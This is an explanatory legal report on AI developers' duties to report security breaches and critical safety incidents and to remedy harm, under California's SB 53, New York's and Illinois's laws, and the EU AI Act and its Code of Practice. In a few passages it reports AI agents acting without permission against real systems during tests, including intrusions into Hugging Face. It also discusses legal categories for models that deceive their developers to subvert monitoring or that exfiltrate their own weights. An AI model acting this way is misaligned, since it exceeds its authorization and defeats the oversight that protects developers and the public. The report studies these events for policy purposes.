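# Legal duties of AI developers to report security breaches and remedy continuing harm

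## Reporting duties, remediation duties and where they come from

When an intruder breaks into an AI company, or the company's system injures someone, the company may have both reporting and remediation duties. A reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell an authority, the people affected or the public about the incident. A remediation duty is a legal obligation to stop, contain, repair or warn about a continuing harm. A company can meet one duty and breach the other, for example by reporting an incident on time but leaving the faulty system running. Some of these duties come from new laws on AI, and others come from older laws on data breaches, investors, defective products and online platforms, which legislators wrote with other businesses in mind.

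### Developers, models and incidents

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that New York and Illinois have since used as a template, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations in training, including later fine-tuning. AGORA's archive of AI legislation has the text under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

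Training produces model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, which are stored in ordinary computer files. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, and the developer cannot disable that copy the way a company can reset a stolen password.

Internal use means a developer's own use of a model, including testing, whether or not the model ever reaches a customer. A model can cause harm before it is released. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, and two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, each published accounts of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) acting without permission against real systems and people during tests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute alone recorded nineteen such events across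 ten test runs.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions of "incident" in use and finds two groups. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, counts events that harmed people, property or the environment, as well as events that nearly did. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the EU AI Act count mainly harm that has occurred. The EU Act and the California and New York laws define a narrower reportable event rather than "incident" on its own. The EU calls it a "serious incident" and the states call it a "critical safety incident". An event can therefore be listed in a public database without meeting any of these legal definitions.

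A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Security researchers got into its exposed database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million tokens that programs use to log in. Little harm followed, but someone malicious could have done a great deal of harm with the same access.

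### The parts of a reporting duty

A working reporting duty specifies who must report, to whom, what triggers the report, when it is due, what it must contain, and the consequence of failing to report. The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, covers all six. An organisation that suffers a breach of personal data must describe it to a named supervisory authority within 72 hours or risk a fine.

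The contents of a report depend on what the authority intends to do with it. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the European Commission's draft form initially covers only what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the root cause to a final report. The OECD's framework includes much more at the outset, such as whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor and whether misuse or human error played a part. A short first form suits a regulator that will investigate for itself, but it may yield very little if nobody follows up.

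Schwab and colleagues examined how many of twenty "middle-power" jurisdictions have a complete reporting duty. These jurisdictions host no frontier developer but matter as markets or rule-makers, and they include Brazil, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the European Union itself. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers read the full text of statutes, regulations, guidance, strategies and pending bills, and they put the findings for every jurisdiction to outside experts. To count as complete, a duty must specify who receives the report, what event triggers it, the time limit, and the consequences if the company does not report. They argue that a duty missing any of these cannot be enforced in practice. Where a completed search under a fixed procedure found no provision, they recorded a "confirmed absence", which does not prove that no rule exists.

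The search produced 105 database records (not countries) on serious incident reporting. Only 27 were provisions that impose or recommend some kind of report, and the other 78 were confirmed absences of any such provision. Eight jurisdictions, including Canada, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, had no reporting duty, and France and Germany had only the duties that apply through EU law.

Most of the 27 provisions are incomplete. Six set a definite deadline. Many of the others use words such as "promptly" or "immediately", or leave the deadline to rules that nobody has yet made, so they don't fix a point at which a company is late. Nineteen state no consequence for failing to report. Only three set both a deadline and a consequence, two in the EU AI Act and one in a Brazilian rule about AI in the courts. Outside the EU, Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty in force that requires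 a model's provider to report a serious incident. They found no binding duty anywhere in the sample to report a near miss.

These counts are limited because the study leaves out the United States and China, where most frontier developers are. It also records what texts require, which can differ from what companies do. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies read ministry guidance as an order, although it has no legal force. The researchers based their criteria partly on the EU AI Act, which helps the EU score well. They also searched only for duties triggered by actual harm, so they would have missed a law that covers only near misses. Still, a separate survey with a different method had a broadly similar result. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries on public information up to the end of August 2026 and found reasonably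 stable arrangements for incident reporting and near-miss sharing in only about a quarter of them.

### What it can mean to remedy a harm

"Remedy" covers at least six different acts, and a law that requires one may be silent on the rest.

- Stopping the system means switching it off, or switching off the feature that does the damage.
- Containing it means limiting the spread while some of the service continues. A developer can cut a model's permissions, reduce its functions or roll it back to an earlier version.
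- Telling the victims lets them protect themselves, for example by changing passwords or seeking medical help. This act belongs to reporting and to remediation at once.
- Repair means correcting the fault and restoring whatever the system damaged.
- Withdrawal or recall takes the product out of circulation. That is simple for a model that runs on the developer's own servers and close to impossible for weights that strangers have downloaded.
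- Compensation is money for the injured, usually after a lawsuit or a settlement.

The difference matters most when harm continues after its cause has stopped. For example, after a company disables an image generator, the pictures it made continue to circulate. Gomez and colleagues therefore split recovery into four layers: containing the incident, regaining control of the system, restoring the technical state, and restoring the state of society. Existing paperwork does not clearly separate these layers. The European Commission's form has a field for an incident's end date but does not define the term. A company could enter either the day it fixed the system or the day the harm ceased, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, and these dates may be months apart.

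Reporting a harm does not remedy it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, acknowledges that transparency guarantees neither accountability nor redress. Someone with power over the company has to act on what it discloses.

### Where the duties come from

These duties can come from six sources. AI statutes, such as SB 53 and the EU AI Act, place duties on companies because they build or supply a model. Breach-notification laws require organisations that hold personal data to tell individuals, and often a regulator, when an outsider obtains it. Securities law requires companies with public investors to disclose events that would matter to a reasonable investor. Product and negligence law lets injured people sue over a defective product or careless conduct, and can require a maker to warn of dangers it discovers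 after sale. Platform law requires online services to remove certain unlawful material and sometimes to report it to the authorities. Finally, a company's own promises can bind it. Consumer law forbids deceptive statements, and SB 53 forbids large frontier developers from making materially misleading statements about their compliance with their own safety frameworks, which set out how they limit severe risks.

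Applying older law to AI incidents has advantages because the regulator already has powers over the firms, the firms know where to send a report, and courts recognise the harm. But each regime keeps its original trigger for reporting. Schwab and colleagues found eight provisions that route AI incidents through these older regimes. They warn that even a grave AI failure may trigger none of them if it exposes no personal data, interrupts no service and produces no suspicious transaction. South Korea's general AI statute has no channel for reporting serious incidents, so the only route they found there runs through the financial supervisor and covers only financial companies. Regulators can adapt an old trigger. India's computer emergency team, for example, lists AI-assisted exploitation among the events that organisations must report within six hours.

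### Why governments want reports and companies hesitate

The argument for compulsory reporting is that a developer holds the logs, test results and records of misuse, while outsiders learn of a problem only when it surfaces. Bommasani and colleagues argue that regulators would learn from pooled reports about harms that nobody had thought to list in advance, and about weaknesses common to several companies' systems in time to fix them. Gomez and colleagues use the term "detection asymmetry" for the imbalance in which the developer sees the hazard first and has the least incentive to report it.

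Developers also lack information that others have. A developer may see its model give someone dangerous help but never learn what that person did next, because the injury happens outside its systems. Monitoring also has gaps inside those systems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A reporting duty that falls only on developers will therefore leave some harm unreported, which is one reason Bommasani and colleagues favour compulsory reports from developers alongside voluntary ones from users.

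Companies may be reluctant to report because a report can become evidence in a lawsuit, frighten customers and investors, or show rivals how a product works or attackers where it is weak. Making reporting mandatory does not remove these fears. Bommasani and colleagues note low compliance with such requirements in other fields, including the reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines. They recommend safe harbours, which are legal protections for those who come forward, and cite NASA's confidential system for aviation safety reports as an example. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes liability protection or regulatory credit for firms that disclose near misses. India's national guidelines go further and promise that reports to a planned incident database will carry no threat of penalty.

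A legislature can fine a company for failing to report and, in the same statute, keep its report confidential or out of court. Protecting reports is therefore compatible with the view that a duty must carry a consequence. But a legislature cannot easily shield a company from the consequences of reporting that people have already been hurt, since those people will have claims whatever the statute provides.

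Reading reports also costs money. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate in the billions of dollars over ten years for the US agency that handles mandatory cyber-incident reports, and they advise starting with a narrow list of harms so that the agency does not miss important reports among trivial ones. Others want every incident and near miss reported, because small failures can add up to a large one. Much of the uncertainty in current law comes from trying to settle this disagreement in a few lines of statute.

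### Four kinds of ambiguity

**Harm thresholds.** Gomez and colleagues observe that under both SB 53 and the EU AI Act, a duty to report mostly arises only after harm has occurred. A developer whose model weights are stolen and offered for sale may therefore have no duty to report the theft until someone is hurt. International health rules, by contrast, require a single case of smallpox to be reported at once, because it would be too late to contain the disease if officials waited for deaths to confirm the danger. A phrase like "serious harm to a person's health" gives engineers nothing to measure, while a threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage excludes an attack that moderately hurts thousands of people. EU rules on technology failures at financial firms fall between these, with several measurable tests that include 100,000 affected clients or a disruption longer than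 24 hours. The researchers reached these criticisms while testing their own escalation framework on only ten incidents, but the gaps are visible in the legal texts themselves.

Which law applies to an AI incident, if any, depends on how the incident is classified, and the category can be unclear. If an AI agent organizing a hospital's files deletes a week of appointments, that might be a software fault, a data breach, a disruption of critical infrastructure or a loss of control over the model. Nobody has settled whether the same deletion at forty hospitals counts as one incident or forty, and forty minor incidents may never reach a threshold that one large incident would cross. Some harms, such as a chatbot slowly worsening many users' delusions, have no single event to classify. For those, Gomez and colleagues suggest a method from financial services, where firms track fraud losses against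 a baseline and escalate once losses pass a set tolerance.

Laws variously count reporting deadlines from discovery, from awareness or from a finding that the event is important. Suppose an automated monitor flags strange traffic late on Friday night, an engineer reads the alert on Monday morning, and the lawyers conclude on Thursday that it was a break-in. A 72-hour deadline would pass on Monday night if it ran from the alert, but not until the following Sunday if it ran from the lawyers' conclusion. A company that receives thousands of alerts a day can truthfully say that it had the data long before anyone understood it. But if the clock starts only when the company understands the event, the company can gain time by investigating slowly.

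**Who must be told.** If one company's model, running on a second company's servers inside a third company's app, leaks patients' messages in four countries, each company may owe a report to a different regulator, and each may assume that another has warned the patients. Telling a regulator does not by itself discharge a duty to tell victims or investors. Every reporting duty that Schwab and colleagues found requires one actor to report on what lies within its own control, and none creates a body to combine the reports, so it is possible that no one will see the whole event. No authority in their sample is responsible for detecting when the same fault appears in several companies' models at once.

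## California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws modelled on it

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents to the state. The legislature mostly sided with the companies on harm thresholds, making three of the law's four kinds of incident reportable only after harm has happened.

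### Who must report

Every frontier developer must report incidents, whatever its revenue. This includes a company that has only begun training a model, if it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. Only large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. In the text that AGORA archives, the penalty clause covers only these large developers, so a smaller one that conceals an incident breaks the law but does not face a fine under that clause.

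According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the only publicly known frontier developers on 26 January 2026 were xAI and OpenAI, and only OpenAI was a large one. Outsiders can't easily check whether other companies qualify, because the report that a developer must publish with each new model need not state how much computing power was used in training. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and annually after that, but only the legislature can change them.

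### The four critical safety incidents

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk, as the law defines the term, comes true and does harm.
3. People lose control of a frontier model, and this kills or physically injures someone.
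4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

Only the deception category can apply before harm occurs. If thieves copy a developer's weights in March and someone uses the copy to injure a person in October, the theft becomes a critical safety incident only in October, and the developer will know this only if it hears of the injury and can trace it to the stolen copy. Other laws may require the developer to report the theft earlier.

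The catastrophe category depends on the definition of a catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage. Harm from information that the public could already get elsewhere in much the same form is also excluded.

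LawAI points out that the definition excludes any cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out, however large. The definition might also exclude hundreds of deaths from one model if they happen at different times and through separate channels, since they may not arise from a "single incident".

The text also leaves unclear how much harm must actually occur. On the narrower reading, the damage itself must exceed $1 billion. A broader reading would also cover an autonomous cyberattack that threatened several billion dollars of damage and did $900 million before engineers stopped it, because the risk was catastrophic and part of the threatened harm occurred. A company that adopts the narrower reading would have fewer incidents to report.

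The deception category exempts only tests designed to elicit deception, so a model that tricks its developer's monitors during a test of something else, such as its hacking skill, could trigger a report. But the category covers only deception of the model's own developer, not of an outside company. The developer also judges first whether the episode "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", and the statute provides no measure for that. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the law did not cover the intrusion. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called that a mistake.

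### Deadlines, contents and secrecy

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. Companies and members of the public file reports through a confidential portal, which is linked from Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page.

If the developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must report the incident within 24 hours to "an authority" that suits the nature of the incident. This may be a police force or a public safety agency with jurisdiction, and the developer has to work out which one. It must still report to the Office of Emergency Services within the usual 15 days.

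The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. On LawAI's reading, this usually means that some harm has already happened and more is expected, except, again, in cases of deception. The rule is therefore better suited to continuing harm than to harm that is about to begin. It also doesn't require developers to warn the people in danger.

The state's reporting form must cover four items:

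- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain statement describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

The list does not include the cause, the number of people hurt, whether the harm is continuing, or what the company has done about it. A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but doesn't have to. The second item, which requires the company to explain why the event meets the legal definition, could discourage it from reporting a doubtful case.

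Reports are exempt from California's public records law because, according to the legislature, disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Customers and victims may therefore never learn from the state that a report exists. The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing trade secrets, security and public safety. The public gets an annual report with anonymised, combined information, starting in January 2027.

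Large frontier developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, even if no incident has occurred. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and tells the state about. This duty is the part of SB 53 most likely to give officials early warning about an unreleased model, but the summaries are only as informative as the company's own assessments. The law keeps them confidential too.

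### Fines and enforcement

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to report an incident, fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement or breaks its own safety framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The maximum per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers.

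Detecting violations may be the harder problem. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy group's paper, objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. An employee with reasonable cause to believe that the company failed to report an incident can tell the authorities, and the company may not lawfully retaliate, but LawAI notes that the state fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation.

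SB 53's whistleblower chapter has its own, wider definition of a critical safety incident, which includes a theft of model weights that causes only property loss. This definition helps determine which employees have special protection for raising catastrophic risks, but it creates no duty for the company to report.

### How the definition shrank

The legislature had considered a much wider list of incidents. It started from SB 1047, a 2024 bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have required safety testing, outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing among other things that it judged models by their size rather than by how people used them, and commissioned the expert report by Bommasani and colleagues. On 9 July 2025, Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced that SB 53 would expand into a transparency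 law based on that report.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote two analyses of the bill for Assembly hearings, both titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The 16 July analysis sets out amendments that mostly strengthened the bill. For instance, the committee added the 24-hour rule because it doubted that 15 days was fast enough for an emergency or that the Attorney General, who was then to receive the reports, was the right person to respond. The 11 September analysis describes the bill after Wiener had cut it back. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

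| Subject | July 2025 drafts | September 2025 law |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or alteration of weights | Any unauthorised access, alteration or copying | Only where death or bodily injury results |
| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury or property loss | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Any case outside a test designed to elicit it | Must also show materially increased catastrophic risk |
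| Reaching a danger threshold set by the developer | Reportable the first time it happens | Not reportable |
| Cyberattacks within catastrophic risk | Conducting or assisting in one | Conducting one with no meaningful human oversight |
| Scale of a catastrophe | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, lowered to 50 on 16 July, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |

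The threshold category, which the committee added in July and the September text dropped, would have changed the system most. Developers set their own capability thresholds, such as the point at which a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. The July amendments would have required a company to tell the Attorney General the first time a model reached one of these thresholds, even if no accident had occurred.

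The September text also removed or narrowed several other provisions. It dropped the July text's requirement for annual independent audits of each large developer from 2030, with a summary for the Attorney General. The July text had also allowed the Attorney General to change by regulation which developers the law covered; the September text replaced this power with recommendations from the Department of Technology. The revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection, and developers had to provide confidential summaries of their internal-use assessments instead of publishing the assessments.

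The final law replaced the July version's graduated fines, which reached $10 million, with a single cap of $1 million. The July version capped the fine at $10,000 for an unknowing violation that endangered nobody, and gave the developer 30 days to correct a first violation of that kind without a fine. A knowing violation that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe could bring a fine of up to $1 million the first time and $10 million after that. The final law has no grace period. A developer could in theory now be fined more for a late document than under the July version, although the maximum fine for repeated and dangerous concealment is much lower.

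### The reasons for narrowing it

According to the committee's September analysis, the cuts were meant "to address opposition concerns". Those concerns came mainly from trade groups. The Chamber of Progress argued that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague and that companies might be investigated for what a model could do rather than what it had done. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies said that the bill treated ordinary misuse of software as a special danger of AI, and that a developer could not report incidents in systems other companies had built on its model. They also objected to giving the Attorney General power over the law's scope and wanted more time to investigate before a report was due. Others had warned that there were too few qualified auditors. Anthropic supported the bill. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*,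 described the law as weakened after lobbying by the tech industry.

Some of the changes address these objections. An injury is easier to recognise than a dangerous capability, and a company can usually tell when it happened. But complaints about vague or speculative risks don't obviously apply to the theft of model weights. An intruder either reached the files or didn't, and a company can report that without predicting what the thief will do.

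The narrower definition also fits badly with the committee's stated purpose for the reporting system, which was to catch potential harms before they became catastrophes. In July the committee's analysis quoted Bommasani and colleagues on the value of collecting near misses, and argued that accountability should not wait for a catastrophic safety incident. By September the bill excluded most near misses from compulsory reporting. Only the deception category, the confidential summaries and voluntary reports are left to serve the original purpose.

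### What SB 53 requires by way of remedy

SB 53 contains no general duty to stop, contain or repair a harm. A large frontier developer must describe in its safety framework how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and it must do what it describes. If a company commits in its framework to withdrawing a model within an hour of a certain kind of failure, leaving the model running longer is a violation. If the company promises only an appropriate response, the Attorney General will struggle to prove a violation. A company can also rewrite its framework if it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. Smaller frontier developers do not have to write a framework.

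Earlier texts went further than the final SB 53. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and would have let the Attorney General seek court orders and damages. The July version of SB 53 would only have required a developer to disclose whether it could promptly shut down the model copies it controlled, whom it would notify in an incident and how quickly. The final law doesn't specifically require any of this. *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS's comparison of frontier AI rules, finds that none of the newer state bills it examined in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan has a shutdown requirement.

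LawAI concludes that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in where nobody has broken the law. A developer that reports a continuing harm on time and follows a minimal response plan could owe nothing more under SB 53. Injured people can still sue under other laws, which the act leaves in place.

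### New York and Illinois

New York similarly narrowed its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE). The version the legislature passed in June 2025 carried fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a revised version that December. According to CSIS, the signed text lacks whistleblower protections and the original bill's compulsory audits. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the maximum fine for a first violation as $1 million, the same as California's.

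Illinois kept the audits in its SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

| Point | How the three laws compare |
|---|---|
| In force | California since January 2026; New York and Illinois from January 2027 |
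| Trigger | A critical safety incident in all three |
| Deadline | California: 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger. New York: 72 hours |
| Regulator and penalty | California: reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York: up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Independent audit | Illinois: compulsory every year from 2028. California and New York: optional |

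From 2027, New York's three-day deadline will matter more than California's fifteen-day one for a developer that both states cover, because a company that has already prepared a report for New York has little reason to delay telling California. It will probably still have to file separately in each state, because SB 53 lets a company comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard that the Office of Emergency Services has approved, but not by meeting another state's law.

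Under the Illinois law, an auditor who can see a company's internal records might find an incident that the company failed to report or wrongly judged too minor. California has no equivalent audit, so an employee would have to come forward. But an audit can't widen the definition of an incident, so a theft of model weights that Illinois law doesn't make reportable would stay unreported however thorough the audit.

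### Sorting the reports, and bills to amend the law

How much California learns from incident reports will depend partly on how officials handle them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, advises on putting SB 53 into practice. It describes how to sort incident information as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years, along with which companies to cover and how much detail to expect in safety frameworks. It also urges the state to ensure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. The report's writers know the law well, but not all of them are outsiders. One has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another, who helped lead the governor's working group, now works at Anthropic.

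The current form will make reports difficult to sort. The office must review every report from a frontier developer, but a report with only the four required items won't necessarily show whether people are still in danger. Users can also report events that fall below the legal threshold. Those reports could reveal a pattern across several companies, but only if someone reads and compares them, and the statute lets the office decide whether to review reports from the public.

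Pressure to widen SB 53 grew during 2026. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had opposed, Constantin reported (*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In October state lawmakers questioned AI executives at a committee hearing and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards, Leathley reported (*California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, 2026).

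Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had chaired the committee that analysed SB 53, introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on 7 December, the first day of the new legislative session. The Assembly's speaker is a co-author. In *RTFB*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) supports the bill because he thinks it brings SB 53 closer to what it should have been from the start, though he expects the legislature to fix some technical problems first. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) lists independent oversight of frontier developers among the aims of the session's new AI bills. Such oversight would restore something like the outside checking that SB 53 lost in September 2025.

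## The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents

The EU AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. Article 55 covers providers of the most capable general-purpose models, including the frontier developers. Article 73 covers providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Both articles use the same definition of a serious incident, but their deadlines, regulators and starting dates differ.

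### What Article 55 requires

The Act calls the most capable models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Regardless of the provider's revenue, it presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

Under *Article 55*, the provider of such a model must "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The report goes to the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models within the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. The duty began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists 2 August 2027 as the deadline for providers of models that were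 already on the market.

A provider has to start keeping records before anything goes wrong. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm network act legal, the Commission's reasoning is that by the time a company learns of an incident, it may already have lost or overwritten the information about what led to it.

Article 55 sets no deadline in days. It requires providers to report possible corrective measures but does not order them to take those measures, although a separate clause requires them to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The article does not require providers to warn victims.

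### The four kinds of serious incident

Under the definition in Article 3(49), an incident involving an AI system, or a malfunction of one, is serious if it results in one of four outcomes, even indirectly. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is the fullest official interpretation of this definition. The draft expressly does not cover Article 55, and the Commission had not published a final version by summer 2026. But both articles use the same definition, and the law firm Latham & Watkins suggests in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) that providers of general-purpose models use the draft as a reference point.

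**Death or serious harm to a person's health** counts as a serious incident even if there is only one victim. Under the draft, serious harm includes life-threatening injuries, conditions that put someone in hospital, temporary or permanent impairment of a bodily function, and psychological disease that keeps a person from significant life activities. A chatbot that contributes to one user's breakdown could therefore cause a serious incident.

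**Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.** The disruption must be both serious and irreversible. The draft's examples of irreversible disruption include a power substation that would take years to replace and the loss of patient records that nobody can reliably reconstruct. A week-long blackout, however serious, might therefore fall outside this category if engineers fully repair the damage. Under the draft, a company that still can't tell after two days whether the damage is irreversible should submit an initial report anyway.

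**Infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights.** The Commission reads this as covering only infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale. Read literally, the text could also cover a single unlawful decision about one person, because it omits the word "serious". One example of a large-scale infringement is a credit-scoring system that excludes people whose names come from a certain region. Protection of personal data is also a fundamental right in the EU, so a large leak caused by an AI system could qualify.

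**Serious harm to property or the environment.** The draft treats property damage as serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose. The cost of the damage is not decisive but should "in any case exceed 5%" of the purchase price. This test produces odd results, since a ruined €300 laptop would pass it but a €40 million repair to a €1 billion factory would not. According to a footnote, seriousness should generally also reflect the scale and monetary value of the harm, which might exclude the laptop but doesn't make the factory damage count as serious. The test is also hard to apply to a copied database, which may never have had a purchase price. For environmental harm, the draft uses criteria from other EU laws: how far the damage extends, how long it lasts and whether anyone can reverse it.

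### Indirect harm

The draft uses a "but for" test for causation. An incident caused the harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred in the same form without it. For example, if an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor relying on the result gives the wrong treatment, the system has indirectly harmed the patient.

The Commission would exclude harm that results from wrong or unexpected use, but include "reasonably foreseeable misuse". This distinction is workable for a product with one purpose but much less useful for a general-purpose model, because developers foresee many kinds of misuse and test for them before release. If a criminal uses a model to write software that disables a hospital, the developer can hardly call the misuse unforeseeable. It might argue instead that nothing malfunctioned, because the model wrote working code as requested. The draft defines a malfunction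 to include unexpected behaviour, but it does not settle this case.

The definition also refers to an AI system, while Article 55 regulates models. A model becomes part of a system when someone combines it with other software, such as a chat application. Thieves could copy a model's weights without any system malfunctioning and before any of the four harms has happened. On the Act's wording alone, the theft may therefore go unreported, as it can in California.

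### Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice

The Commission published a voluntary code for providers of general-purpose models in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), contains ten commitments, the ninth of which covers serious incidents. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) call it the most operationally detailed EU instrument on incident reporting in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, a paper on reporting attacks against AI agents.

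Commitment 9 replaces "without undue delay" with four deadlines for an initial report:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying out of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

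The deadline starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A suspicion "with reasonable likelihood" is enough to require a report, so a company gains little by delaying its final conclusion about the cause. The Code allows later reports in "exceptional circumstances" but does not define them.

The five-day category goes beyond the four outcomes in the Act. The Code defines exfiltration of weights as access to them, or their transfer from secure storage, by an unauthorised actor or by the model itself. A signatory would therefore have to report a theft of weights to the AI Office even if nobody was hurt, whereas California would require a report only after an injury.

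A company could make two textual arguments for not reporting a model's theft, but neither is very strong. First, the deadlines apply when the model's "involvement" led to the breach, and in an ordinary theft the model is only the thing stolen. Second, the Code gives priority to the Act's definitions, so a theft that has harmed nobody might not be a serious incident. However, the Code expressly mentions theft by outsiders, and its five-day category would have little purpose if companies could wait for an injury before reporting. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* also lists the exfiltration of weights as a serious incident without requiring further harm.

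### What a report must contain

The initial report must cover seven matters, to the best of the company's knowledge:

- when the incident started and ended
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the material that shows the model's involvement
- what the company has done or intends to do in response
- what it recommends that the authorities do

A root-cause analysis can follow later. The analysis must describe the model's outputs, the inputs that contributed to them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The company must also report related patterns from its monitoring, which can include near misses, though a near miss alone does not require a report. If the company lacks some of the information, it must record that in the report.

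This is much more than California's form requires, and the response item is especially useful to a regulator dealing with continuing harm. The company must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. It must submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the company has adopted corrective measures to rectify the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. Switching off the faulty model may therefore not be enough to end the updates. The words "if possible" are open to dispute, and the company is the first to judge whether it has done enough.

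Signatories must also look for incidents outside their own logs, in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must make it easier for users and for companies that build on their models to report problems. Developers often can't see what happens after their model gives someone a harmful answer, and these measures partly address that. Signatories may group similar incidents in one report if they meet the deadline for the first incident. They must keep their records for at least five years.

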